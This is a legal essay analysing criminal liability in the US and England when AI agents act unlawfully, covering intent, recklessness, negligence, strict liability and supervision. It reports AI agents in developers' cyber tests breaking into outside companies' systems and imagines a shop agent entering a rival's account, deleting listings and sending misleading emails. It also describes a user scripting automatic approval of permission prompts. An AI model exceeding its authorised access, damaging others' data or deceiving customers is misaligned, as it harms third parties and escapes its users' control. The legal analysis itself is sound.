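The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors says they must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorised (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The manual does not bind judges, but a prosecutor who could not meet this standard would be unlikely to bring the case.

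The prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant meant to get into the computer and knew the facts that made this unauthorised. Wilful blindness may help to prove knowledge. If somebody sends an agent into a particular account and deliberately avoids finding out whose it is, a court may treat them as if they knew. Wilful blindness is much less help in proving intent, because avoiding a fact about a computer does not show that the person meant to enter it.

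### Whose intention counts

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to imagine OpenAI's reports with "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent". The result, Ohm said, would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession. This is a good way to show how serious the acts were. However, the substitution also adds a human being who knew that the servers belonged to somebody else and decided to enter them. The real case has no such person, as far as the published reports show. Even with a human employee, the confession would be the employee's, and a manager who knew nothing of the plan would not be guilty of the break-in merely for having set the task. (The rules for convicting the company itself are different.)

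The legal news site Above the Law instead attributes the intention to the models, since they deliberately tried to get into Hugging Face. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* rejects this because it would mean treating the agent as a person. The approach also leaves the prosecutor with nobody to charge, unless a court is willing to transfer the agent's apparent intention to the company.

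Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that a court would. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report by Tucker (2026), he said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to do this. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that a CFAA charge was not something to pursue under the Act's present wording. He also doubted that amending the Act would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

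Other lawyers are more open to prosecution. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He did not say which statutes. If the CFAA is one of them, prosecutors would have to show that the access was intentional, not just reckless.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "reckless". Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he describes a reckless company as one that was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead. That is close to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. The Code's definition of recklessness requires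 much less, and the events of May to July make that kind of recklessness easier to argue against OpenAI's staff, though the CFAA would still not cover them.

### Whether repetition makes a break-in knowing

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that companies can no longer say they did not know their agents might behave like this. In Kajunju's view, only the first company could say so, and after a second, third or fourth incident, the next one is "at a minimum knowing".

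The argument depends on when each company found out, which the order of the incidents does not reliably show. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May, but OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July. Anthropic first saw signs of trouble on 23 July and suspended its cybersecurity tests that day. So when Gemini got into the three companies, Google had no public incident to learn from, even though a later list would show it as the fourth company to disclose.

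Kajunju's argument is stronger for tests that began after July, but the companies running them would still know only that a break-in might happen. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so somebody who knows that figure and starts one more run is aware of a small risk but far from practically certain of a break-in. Somebody who repeats the whole series unchanged should expect about six break-ins and can be almost sure of at least one. That would be very hard to excuse, although the near-certainty is about the whole series rather than any one run. The figure also comes from runs in which Anthropic had asked Claude to attack something, so the rate for other work could be quite different.

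Even proof of knowledge may not be enough. The access offence originally covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986 because it was worried about convicting people who strayed into somebody else's files, and wanted prosecutors to concentrate on those who clearly meant to enter. Kajunju could reasonably say that Congress was protecting a different sort of defendant, since a company that runs an agent despite knowing what it may do has not strayed anywhere. But "intentionally" is a more demanding word, and a court that applied the rule of lenity would be reluctant to read it as covering a risk the defendant hoped to avoid.

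Repetition could still prove intention in an extreme case. If an agent broke into somebody's system on nearly every run, and the developer kept starting it with the same access, a jury might well conclude that the developer wanted what the break-ins produced. An English jury could also find intention if the developer foresaw that a break-in was virtually certain. None of the four companies has publicly reported break-ins at anywhere near that frequency.

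Repetition clearly matters in negligence claims. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that victims suing an AI company would probably have to show that it failed to guard against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier as incidents accumulate. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to somebody who keeps a tiger and does not lock the cage. The comparison fits carelessness, and perhaps recklessness, but someone who leaves the cage unlocked does not usually intend the tiger to attack anyone.

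### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same results as the American access offence. It requires an intent to obtain access that the defendant knows to be unauthorised, but the intent need not concern any particular computer or data. A seller who tells an agent to get into whichever competitor's account it can is therefore covered. The developers are not, because the systems they meant to access were test systems.

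Section 3, by contrast, applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows at the time that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. It does not require access, and "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done.

This wording gives an English prosecutor an argument that the American statute does not. Suppose a user realises that an agent may delete a stranger's data and runs it anyway without good reason. The prosecutor could argue that the user caused the deletion, was reckless about it, and knew that the stranger had not agreed to it. On that reading, section 3 punishes reckless damage by an agent even if the user never meant the agent to enter the stranger's system.

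The defence would answer that nobody can know an act is unauthorised without knowing that it will happen. When the user pressed enter, the deletion was only a possibility, and the one act the user certainly did, sending a prompt, was allowed. The defence's reading seems more natural for a section that requires knowledge "at the time", and it fits the general presumption that a serious offence requires a guilty mind. But the prosecutor's reading is not absurd, and it would matter a great deal to users who had doubts about their agents, though less to Anthropic, whose staff thought no outside computer was within reach.

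### What prosecutors have said and done

On 2 June 2026, before any of the disclosures, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Cohen and colleagues, section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal purpose. The order changes prosecutors' priorities, but the words "illegally" and "unlawfully" refer back to the statute, and an executive order cannot remove an element of an offence. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they tell clients that companies which test or deploy agents with reduced safeguards may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), also a client alert, accepts that the order does not expand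 the Act's scope.

FBI director Kash Patel took a narrow view of the incidents at a congressional hearing in September. He called them "the new frontier" and said the bureau should pursue people who create models that go rogue "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish people who had created something lawfully if a criminal then altered it, but no outside criminal had altered OpenAI's agents. If the FBI followed his emphasis on intention, it would not pursue cases based on recklessness. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader view, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

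There is little public record of enforcement against the companies. As of 30 July, Alston & Bird had found no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Tucker reports that the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation by 24 September. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was facing a civil lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September. Hugging Face chose not to sue.

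Prosecutors may also have practical reasons to hesitate. The developers were testing for dangerous abilities, which governments want them to do, and most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies' own reports. A prosecution might discourage both the testing and the reporting. But a company should not be able to avoid prosecution simply by publishing a frank account of what it did, and an ordinary user who had caused the same damage could hardly expect similar leniency.

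### From a developer's test to an ordinary user

The case against the seller in the shop example is in some ways weaker than the case against the developers, who told their agents to attack something and switched off safeguards so that the agents could do it. The seller asked for a better ranking and used the product unmodified. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the safeguards on their released products would have detected or blocked what happened in the tests. A seller who had read about Hugging Face could therefore reasonably have concluded that the danger came from laboratory testing rather than from released products.

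In another respect, the seller has less of an excuse than Anthropic. Anthropic could say that it thought its agents were cut off from the internet, but the seller deliberately connected its agent and gave it an email account. The most similar recent incident was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel*, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's usual cyber safeguards. The agent's activity broke the rules of the code-hosting site GitHub. However, breaking a website's rules may be only a breach of contract, and giving an agent internet access is ordinary.

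Alston & Bird divides ordinary cases into those where the user orders a hack, those where the user gives broad instructions, and those where the agent does something nobody anticipated. For broad instructions, the firm suggests that a court might ask whether unauthorised access was "sufficiently foreseeable" to satisfy the CFAA's mental element. Foreseeability alone is a test of negligence, and it would be odd for a court to find that a user intended the access merely because a wiser person would have seen the danger. The firm's list of relevant evidence is more useful: ignored warnings, disabled safety controls, repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour and excessive permissions. These can all help show what a user expected, and a jury may infer from them that the user wanted it to happen.

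A seller who suspected nothing has committed none of these offences. In the United States, a seller whose agent had used a supplier's account the month before has probably committed none of them either. That seller may well have been reckless about a break-in, but did not intend to get into the rival's account, so the reckless-damage offence does not apply. In England, the prosecutor could at least try a charge under section 3.

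A seller who recklessly lets an agent loose on the internet is not convicted, but the result changes if the seller intends the agent to get into the rival's account. Suppose the seller finds the rival's password online and tells the agent to log in and copy the rival's prices. The agent does so, then deletes the listings without being asked. The seller has intentionally accessed the account without authorisation, and is guilty of the basic offence under the CFAA as soon as the agent obtains the prices. For the deletions, the prosecutor can use (a)(5)(B) if the seller was aware that the agent might damage something. If the seller never thought of that risk, (a)(5)(C) may still apply, because it requires no fault about the damage.

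A mistake about whose account it is can protect a seller who approved the login. Suppose the agent asks whether it may sign in to another shop, and the seller, who owns two, says yes, thinking it is the second one. The seller intended that login but was unaware of the fact that made it unauthorised. If the seller then reads in the log that the account is the rival's and types "carry on", the seller is now aware of that fact, and any deletions after that message are much harder to blame on the agent.

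## Negligence and strict liability: guilt without awareness

A seller who never imagined that the agent might break the law was neither reckless nor wilfully blind. The seller may still be guilty of a negligence or strict liability offence, because neither requires awareness of a risk. In the shop case, both kinds of offence apply more easily to the agent's emails than to its break-in.

### What makes negligence criminal

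Under section 2.02(2)(d) of the Model Penal Code (reproduced by UMKC School of Law), a person is negligent about an element of an offence if they "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will result from their conduct. Failing to perceive the risk must also be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The risk must be as serious as the one required for recklessness.

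The jury considers the circumstances the defendant knew about, which matters when a seller knew the facts but missed their meaning. Suppose the seller read in a log last month that the agent had signed in to a supplier's account, but assumed the supplier had arranged this. If the seller saw no danger of a break-in, they were not reckless. A jury could still find that a reasonable person reading the same line would have seen the danger.

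Negligence is much easier to prove in a civil claim than in a prosecution. e-lawresources' *R v Bateman* quotes English judges explaining in 1925 that how far the defendant fell short of reasonable care does not matter in a civil case, because the award depends on the damage. In a criminal court, how far the defendant fell short is the main question. New Jersey's definition of negligence, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), explicitly excludes "the standards applied in civil cases". The rival might therefore win damages from the seller for careless use of the agent on evidence that falls far short of proving a crime.

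### When somebody dies

The most serious English offence of negligence is gross negligence manslaughter. In *Bateman*, the court quashed a doctor's conviction and held that negligence is criminal only if it shows "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it deserves punishment. A Cambridge lecturer said in *Medicine, Mistakes and Manslaughter* (2009) that criminal negligence is more than normal negligence, "but how much more, we don't really know".

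The House of Lords approved this approach in *R v Adomako* (1994), where it upheld an anaesthetist's conviction. According to e-lawresources' *R v Adomako*, an oxygen pipe came loose during an eye operation, the anaesthetist missed the obvious signs, and the patient died.

A prosecutor must now prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and caused the death by negligently breaching it. The prosecutor must also prove it was reasonably foreseeable that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death. A risk of serious injury is not enough. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins Dixon MPM North West Ltd* (2021), a note on a later prosecution, gives the Court of Appeal's definition of a serious risk as "much more than minimal or remote". Finally, the conduct must have been "truly exceptionally bad", a phrase from the case law that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) uses in its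 guidance to prosecutors, *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*.

Two medical cases suggest how this might apply to a user who does not check what an agent is doing. In *R v Misra* (2004), two hospital doctors did not realise that a patient was seriously ill with an infection after a knee operation. His temperature and pulse were high, his blood pressure was low, and nurses had raised concerns. Neither doctor looked at his blood test results, which were on the hospital computer. The jury convicted both, and the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he later died of a condition that a proper examination could have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because a court may not take into account what a defendant would have learned by doing the job properly.

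Suppose a care home lets an agent control a machine that dispenses residents' medicine, and the manager never opens the agent's log. The log shows that the agent is confusing two residents, and one of them dies of an overdose. Under *Rose*, the prosecutor cannot rely on what the manager would have learned from the log. If a nurse had twice reported that the resident was hard to wake after taking the medicine, the case would look much more like *Misra*. The prosecutor could also rely on the manager's original decision to let the agent control the machine, because it is obvious without the log that a machine dispensing strong painkillers with no limit on the dose may kill somebody.

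Never having used an agent before would help a manager only to a limited extent. According to the CPS, courts measure care by the role a person takes on, although poor training can affect whether a breach was gross. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have accepted what they did, but few professions have yet settled what counts as acceptable use of an agent. According to Hörnle's summary of Janneke de Snaijer's work on surgical robots, Swiss law requires surgeons to use new technology but, in de Snaijer's view, holds them responsible for robots' actions to an unreasonable degree.

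### How few offences rest on negligence

Most offences of negligence protect life and safety.

| Offence | What negligence must lead to or involve |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence manslaughter (England) | A death, in breach of a duty of care |
| Negligent homicide (Model Penal Code) | A death |
| Assault (Model Penal Code) | Bodily injury with a deadly weapon |
| Criminal mischief (Model Penal Code) | Damage to tangible property by fire, explosives or similarly dangerous means |
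| Careless driving (England) | Driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver |
| False advertising (California) | An untrue or misleading statement made in order to sell something |

Fraud and hacking do not appear in the table because fraud requires dishonesty, which cannot be inadvertent, and the main hacking offences require intention or knowledge about the access. The Code's criminal mischief offence would not cover the deleted listings either, because they are not tangible and the agent did not use anything like fire or explosives.

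Users are at greater risk of conviction in New York, Montana and Oregon, where negligence is the default for statutes that specify no state of mind. A seller whose agent broke such a statute could be guilty without having thought of the risk, but only if failing to think of it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. The fact that others also leave their agents running overnight would help the seller's defence, as it would with recklessness.

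California's false advertising offence is unusual because it protects customers' money. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025), applies to anyone who, to sell something, makes an untrue or misleading statement about it to the public, or causes one to be made, if they know or "by the exercise of reasonable care" should know that it is untrue or misleading. The maximum penalty is six months in a county jail and a $2,500 fine. The wording refers to ordinary care and does not require a gross deviation from it. If the agent's emails exaggerated the quality of the seller's own products, a prosecutor could argue that reading a few of them would have revealed the problem. The statute fits less well if the agent lied only about the rival, because the statement must concern what the defendant is selling.

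Some writers doubt that negligence suits AI at all. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that every kind of legal liability depends on foreseeability, and that some AI systems cause harm nobody could foresee. Krook takes a middle position. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, so the user might be responsible if the email is defamatory. But a user cannot foresee all of the hundreds of decisions that may follow a prompt. Krook expects users' liability to grow as the dangers become common knowledge.

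Another way to deal with unpredictability is to treat exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot as negligent in itself. Hörnle considers this approach for the people who build and program robots, and thinks it might be reasonable when such robots first reach the market but doubts that it is a good long-term solution. It would work even less well for users. If everyone who ran an agent were negligent for that reason alone, running one could hardly be a gross deviation from what reasonable people do.

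### The presumption against strict liability

Judges in both countries are reluctant to convict people who did nothing blameworthy. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), a teacher let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, relying on the presumption that an offence requires a guilty mind. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took old bomb casings from an air force range, thinking the air force had abandoned them. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction for taking government property and refused to treat Congress's silence about intent as a decision to remove the requirement.

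Legislatures override the presumption mainly when they regulate activities that can harm the public, such as selling food, handling medicines, driving and discharging waste. In *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain* (1986), the House of Lords held a pharmacy guilty of supplying medicines on forged prescriptions, although nobody suggested that its staff had been careless. An online pharmacy that left prescription checks to an AI agent would have no better defence. Strict liability is usually justified on the grounds that it keeps businesses vigilant and that many of these offences carry small penalties and little stigma.

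The Model Penal Code restricts absolute liability more tightly. Section 2.05 allows it for violations, minor infractions that the Code does not class as crimes. For offences in other statutes, it allows absolute liability only where a legislative purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

### Misleading and aggressive selling

Under British consumer law, an agent acting for a shop could easily commit two offences that require no proof of the shopkeeper's state of mind. Under section 237(1) of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a trader commits an offence by misleading consumers, for example with false information likely to make the average consumer buy something they otherwise would not. Section 237(3) makes it an offence for a trader to influence consumers' decisions through harassment, coercion or undue influence. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years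 in prison.

Neither subsection mentions a state of mind, but section 237(4), which covers traders who fall short of professional standards towards consumers, requires knowledge or recklessness. This strongly suggests that Parliament deliberately left those words out of the other two subsections, so a court would probably not apply the presumption from *Sweet v Parsley*.

The agent's emails in the shop case fit section 237(1) well, as long as they were likely to affect what customers bought. The false information can be about a product, a trader or anything else relevant to the customer's decision, so the section also covers lies about the rival. Section 237(3) could apply if the seller told the agent to reduce refunds and the agent threatened a customer with legal action the shop had no right to take. The Act lists such threats among the things a court must consider.

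The Act requires an "act or omission by a trader", so the seller could still argue that the agent sent the emails, not the seller. This argument seems weak when the seller deliberately gave the agent an email account for the business, and the word "omission" may also cover a failure to check what the agent sent. However, the Act does not cover the break-in, because it protects consumers and the rival is another business.

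Some traders who would not be reckless under *R v G* are reckless under the Act. Under section 237(5), a trader who fails to consider whether a practice breaches professional standards counts as reckless about it, whether or not they had reason to suspect a breach. A seller who never thought about the agent's emails could therefore also be guilty under section 237(4), if leaving them unchecked fell below those standards.

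Section 238 gives sellers a defence to the misleading and aggressive practice offences. The seller must prove that the offence was due to another person, to information from another person, to a mistake or accident, or to some other cause beyond the seller's control. The seller must also prove that they took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid it. In practice, this turns strict liability into something close to negligence, with the burden of proof on the defendant.

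An agent is not a person, so the seller would probably describe the emails as an accident or as beyond their control. A seller who had relied on the developer's assurances that the agent was truthful could instead blame those assurances, but would normally have to notify the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing. Due diligence is harder to prove. The seller in the shop case gave no instruction about accuracy and read none of the emails. A seller who had restricted the agent to approved product descriptions and regularly read a sample of its emails would have a much better defence.

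### The comparison with dangerous animals

People often compare agents to dangerous animals, as Ivanti's Jack Nelson did with the tiger in an unlocked cage. Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971 to make users strictly liable for what an agent does if they knew it was dangerous. This merges two rules in the Act. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does, regardless of what the keeper knew. The keeper of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only if they knew of the characteristic that made it dangerous. An agent that thousands of shops use without trouble is more like the dog. The Act also covers only civil liability, so it does not show that the comparison justifies criminal punishment.

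Criminal law has stricter rules for dogs. Under section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner commits an offence if their dog is dangerously out of control, meaning there is reason to fear it will injure somebody. In *R v Bezzina* (1994), the Court of Appeal held that this is a strict liability offence, so an owner can be guilty even if the dog had never shown aggression before. But the owner must have contributed to the situation in some way. In *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), police broke down a man's front door to search his home, and his dog attacked them. The court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that it did not matter whether the owner had contributed to the situation. If a hacker took over an AI agent, its user might make a similar argument.

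California requires more. An owner is guilty of a felony if they know an animal is dangerous and keep it without ordinary care, and it kills somebody who had taken reasonable precautions. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the murder charge depended on what Marjorie Knoller knew about the danger to life, but the jury had also convicted her and her husband, Robert Noel, of this lesser offence and of involuntary manslaughter. Noel's position is the closest to a sleeping seller's, because he was not there when the dogs attacked and his guilt depended on what he knew about them and how he had kept them.

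The comparison works best when the seller's own agent has misbehaved before. Like a dog's owner, the seller then knows the agent's history, decides what it can reach and can stop it. Giving the agent the same access after it has used a supplier's account is rather like walking a dog without a muzzle after it has bitten someone.

The comparison is less useful for predicting what an agent will do next. A dog that has bitten somebody is still the same dog the next day, but an agent may behave differently when the user gives it a new task or the developer updates the model. An agent's good record is therefore less reassuring than a dog's, and its bad record may be out of date. Many people also use copies of the same model, so one agent's break-in is evidence about every other agent running on that model, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about a neighbour's dog.

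Courts also cannot extend the dog offences to software, because those offences exist only where a legislature has created them. Under an agent offence modelled on section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act, the seller in the shop case could be guilty without having suspected anything, whereas under the Californian model the prosecutor would have to prove that the seller knew the agent was dangerous.

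## What supervision would keep a user clear of guilt

Neither England nor the United States has a general offence of failing to supervise software. A seller does not commit a crime merely by leaving an agent running all night and never opening its log. But supervision affects what the user knows, how much risk the user takes and whether the user can stop the agent in time, and those facts can determine whether the user is guilty of another offence.

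### When doing nothing is a crime

Criminal law mostly punishes acts. In England, a passer-by who watches a stranger's child drown in a pond commits no offence, even if saving the child would have been easy. Similarly, under section 2.01(3) of the Model Penal Code, an omission counts only if the statute defining the offence provides for it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A user of an agent could have such a duty because of a statute, a responsibility they have taken on, or a danger they have created.

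Some statutes expressly cover omissions. British consumer law, for example, refers to an "act or omission by a trader". A duty to act can also come from a job. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway company paid Pittwood to keep the gate of a level crossing. He left it open, a train hit a cart, and the carter died. Pittwood was guilty of manslaughter even though his contract was with the railway, not the carter. An employee whose job is to watch an agent that controls a building's gas boilers would be in much the same position. A shopkeeper who has clicked "I agree" on terms that require customers to check the agent's work probably would not be, because the shopkeeper has not taken on a job of protecting anyone.

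A person who has created a danger can be guilty of an offence for failing to take "measures that lie within one's power" against it, if they have the state of mind the offence requires when they fail to act. Lord Diplock set out this rule in *R v Miller* (1983). Miller was squatting in a house when he fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress on fire, moved to another room and went back to sleep. He told the police he had nothing to put the fire out with. The fire did £800 of damage. Miller had dropped the cigarette by accident, but he knew about the fire when he walked away from it, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson.

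Under *Miller*, a user who discovers what an agent has done has a fairly limited duty. The duty begins when the user realises that there is a danger, so a seller who is asleep while the agent acts has not yet breached it. It covers only harm that the user can still prevent, and it requires only reasonable steps. The defendant in *Miller* could have met it by calling the fire brigade. A seller could stop the agent, cut off its access and tell the marketplace. If the agent runs on a company's servers and will not stop, contacting the company may be all the seller can do.

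Some harm can still be prevented after the agent has finished. Suppose the marketplace keeps deleted listings for seven days before erasing them, and the seller knows this. If the seller reads the log on the first day and says nothing, they let a temporary loss become permanent.

But *Miller* does not itself create an offence. The charge there was damaging property, which a person can do by letting a fire burn. Deleting listings is not criminal damage in England, so a prosecutor would probably turn to section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, which requires an unauthorised "act". A seller who has read that the agent is inside a rival's account can no longer deny knowing that the access was unauthorised. They could still argue that going back to bed is not an act. The prosecutor would reply that the section includes causing an act to be done, and that the seller did so for as long as they left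 the agent running. No reported case settles the point.

The duty is wider when somebody may die. Gemma Evans gave heroin to her half-sister, who injected it herself and fell seriously ill. Evans saw this but did not call for help for fear of getting into trouble, and her half-sister died. Under *Kennedy*, supplying the drug did not make Evans guilty of causing the death. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter in *Regina v Evans (Gemma)* (2009), because she had helped to create a situation that she knew, "or ought to have known", had become life-threatening. A care home manager whose AI agent is dispensing the wrong medicine could therefore have a duty to act even before realising that lives were at risk.

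American courts also recognise that a person who puts someone in danger has a duty to help them. Courts have mainly applied this duty to physical danger, so it is a weak basis for convicting a user who failed to protect a rival's data.

### Drivers who trusted the car

No court seems to have convicted anyone for failing to supervise an AI agent. The closest prosecutions involve people who were supposed to be watching an automated car.

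Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver of an Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her or determine that she was moving into its path. The authorities said Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

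Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a more culpable state of mind than negligence, but not a death. Because the plea was a compromise, it is weak evidence of whether a jury would have found that she was aware of the risk.

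The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to intervene. The prosecutor said Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer blamed the company for putting her in the car without a second employee.

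In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla near Los Angeles on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when the car left a freeway at 74 miles an hour, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that the case was believed to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest, which means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash* reports that he received two years of probation. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* adds 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours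 of community service. He also had to pay the victims' families more than $23,000.

Experts saw the charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on such systems, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). But both American cases ended in pleas, so neither produced a ruling on how closely a person must watch a machine.

China's Supreme People's Court has been more explicit. In February 2026 it published five guiding cases on road safety, meant to make lower courts decide similar cases alike. China Daily's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) describes one in which a man named Wang, who had been drinking, switched on his car's assisted driving and used an illegal device to defeat the system that checked that he was paying attention. The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite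 autonomous technology* (2026) explains that the device imitated hands gripping the wheel. Wang then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep, and the car stopped in the road near his destination.

Nobody was hurt, but a court in Zhejiang province convicted the driver of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580). The Supreme People's Court held that an assisted driving system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", even if the driver is not in the driver's seat.

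A user who gets tired of an agent's permission requests can create a counterpart to Wang's device by writing a short script that clicks "approve" every time. The script would help a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness, because it is evidence that the user knew about a safeguard and deliberately defeated it. It does not make the user guilty of whatever the agent does next.

### The British immunity for self-driving

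British law does not require some drivers to watch the road. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is a person who is in an authorised vehicle and in a position to control it while its self-driving feature is engaged. Section 47 provides that this person does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, so they are not guilty of running a red light if the car does so by itself.

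Section 48 removes the immunity in several situations. If the car issues a "transition demand", which is a request for the human to take over, the human is generally liable again once the time allowed has passed. A user-in-charge also has no immunity if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. The immunity never covers the condition of the driver, so being drunk at the wheel would remain an offence. A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time to take over had not run out.

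These provisions were not yet in force in the summer of 2026. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or Riad, because it applies only if the government has first authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, and their cars needed somebody to watch them.

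### Why a driver's duty is clearer

Neither arrangement fits an AI agent well. No public authority has certified that a shopping agent can work safely and legally without supervision, so its user has no British-style immunity. But the user is not in Riad's position either, because the law specifies a driver's duties in much more detail than an agent user's.

A driver needs a licence, learns published rules, and must meet the standard of a careful and competent driver. A user of an agent has passed no test, and there is no settled idea of a careful and competent user. Everybody understands that a car can kill somebody within seconds, but an agent may do 500 different things in a night, few of which could hurt anyone physically. Driving law also applies to whoever "drives", and it has special offences for bad driving, some of which require only negligence. The offences most relevant to agents,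 such as hacking and fraud, generally require more than negligence.

People also use agents largely so that they can leave them to work unattended. The Law Commission describes the goal of agents as carrying out complex tasks "with no or minimal human input". A seller who falls asleep while an agent works may be using it just as the developer intended, unlike a driver who misuses Autopilot by falling asleep.

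British regulations restricting the marketing of automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. They seem intended to separate cars that drive themselves from cars that only assist a driver. Nothing similar stops a developer from advertising an AI agent as able to run a shop by itself while telling customers in the terms of service to check everything it does. A seller using the agent could fairly say that the advertisement made the risk seem smaller.

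### What careful supervision consists of

No statute lists what a careful user must do, so the requirements of careful supervision have to come from the mental elements of the offences.

| Step | What it mainly bears on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Before:** set a specific task that the agent can do lawfully | Intention | The user does not foresee a crime as virtually certain |
| State limits in the instructions | Intention and dishonesty | There is a record of what the user did not want |
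| Give the agent only the access it needs | Recklessness | The risk is smaller, and the user has not ignored an easy precaution |
| Read the warnings | Negligence | The user notices what a reasonable person would notice |
| **During:** require approval for payments, new logins and messages to strangers | Knowledge | The user learns the facts in time to refuse |
| Turn on alerts for unusual actions | Wilful blindness | The user has not arranged to stay ignorant |
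| Cap what the agent can spend | Recklessness | The possible harm is smaller |
| **After:** read the record of what the agent did | Negligence and wilful blindness | The user finds problems before the next run |
| Stop the agent and repair what can be repaired | Recklessness, where *Miller* applies | The user does not knowingly let the danger continue |
| Report the problem to those affected | Intention and dishonesty | The user's conduct is hard to reconcile with having wanted the harm |

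Taking all these steps would make a conviction very unlikely, but they go well beyond what the law requires. Skipping half of them does not by itself make a user a criminal.

Restricting what the agent can access probably protects the user most. Krook stresses the prompt, which sets the agent's goals, tasks and limits, but an agent can ignore its prompt. If the user doesn't give it access to an email account, it can't use that account to email customers. Restricting access also helps the user whichever offence the prosecutor chooses, because it makes the harm less likely.

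Written limits are still worth setting. In tests by Lee and colleagues, agents broke rules in the user's own instructions far less often than rules in an internal document. A seller who types "use only my own account" therefore lowers the risk as well as creating evidence. The limit should name the action, because an instruction like "stay within the law" leaves the agent to work out what the law is.

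Reading the warnings is the only step that can make a user's position worse if they do nothing more, because ignoring a warning they have read is evidence of recklessness. Reading them helps only if the user changes something in response or has a good reason not to.

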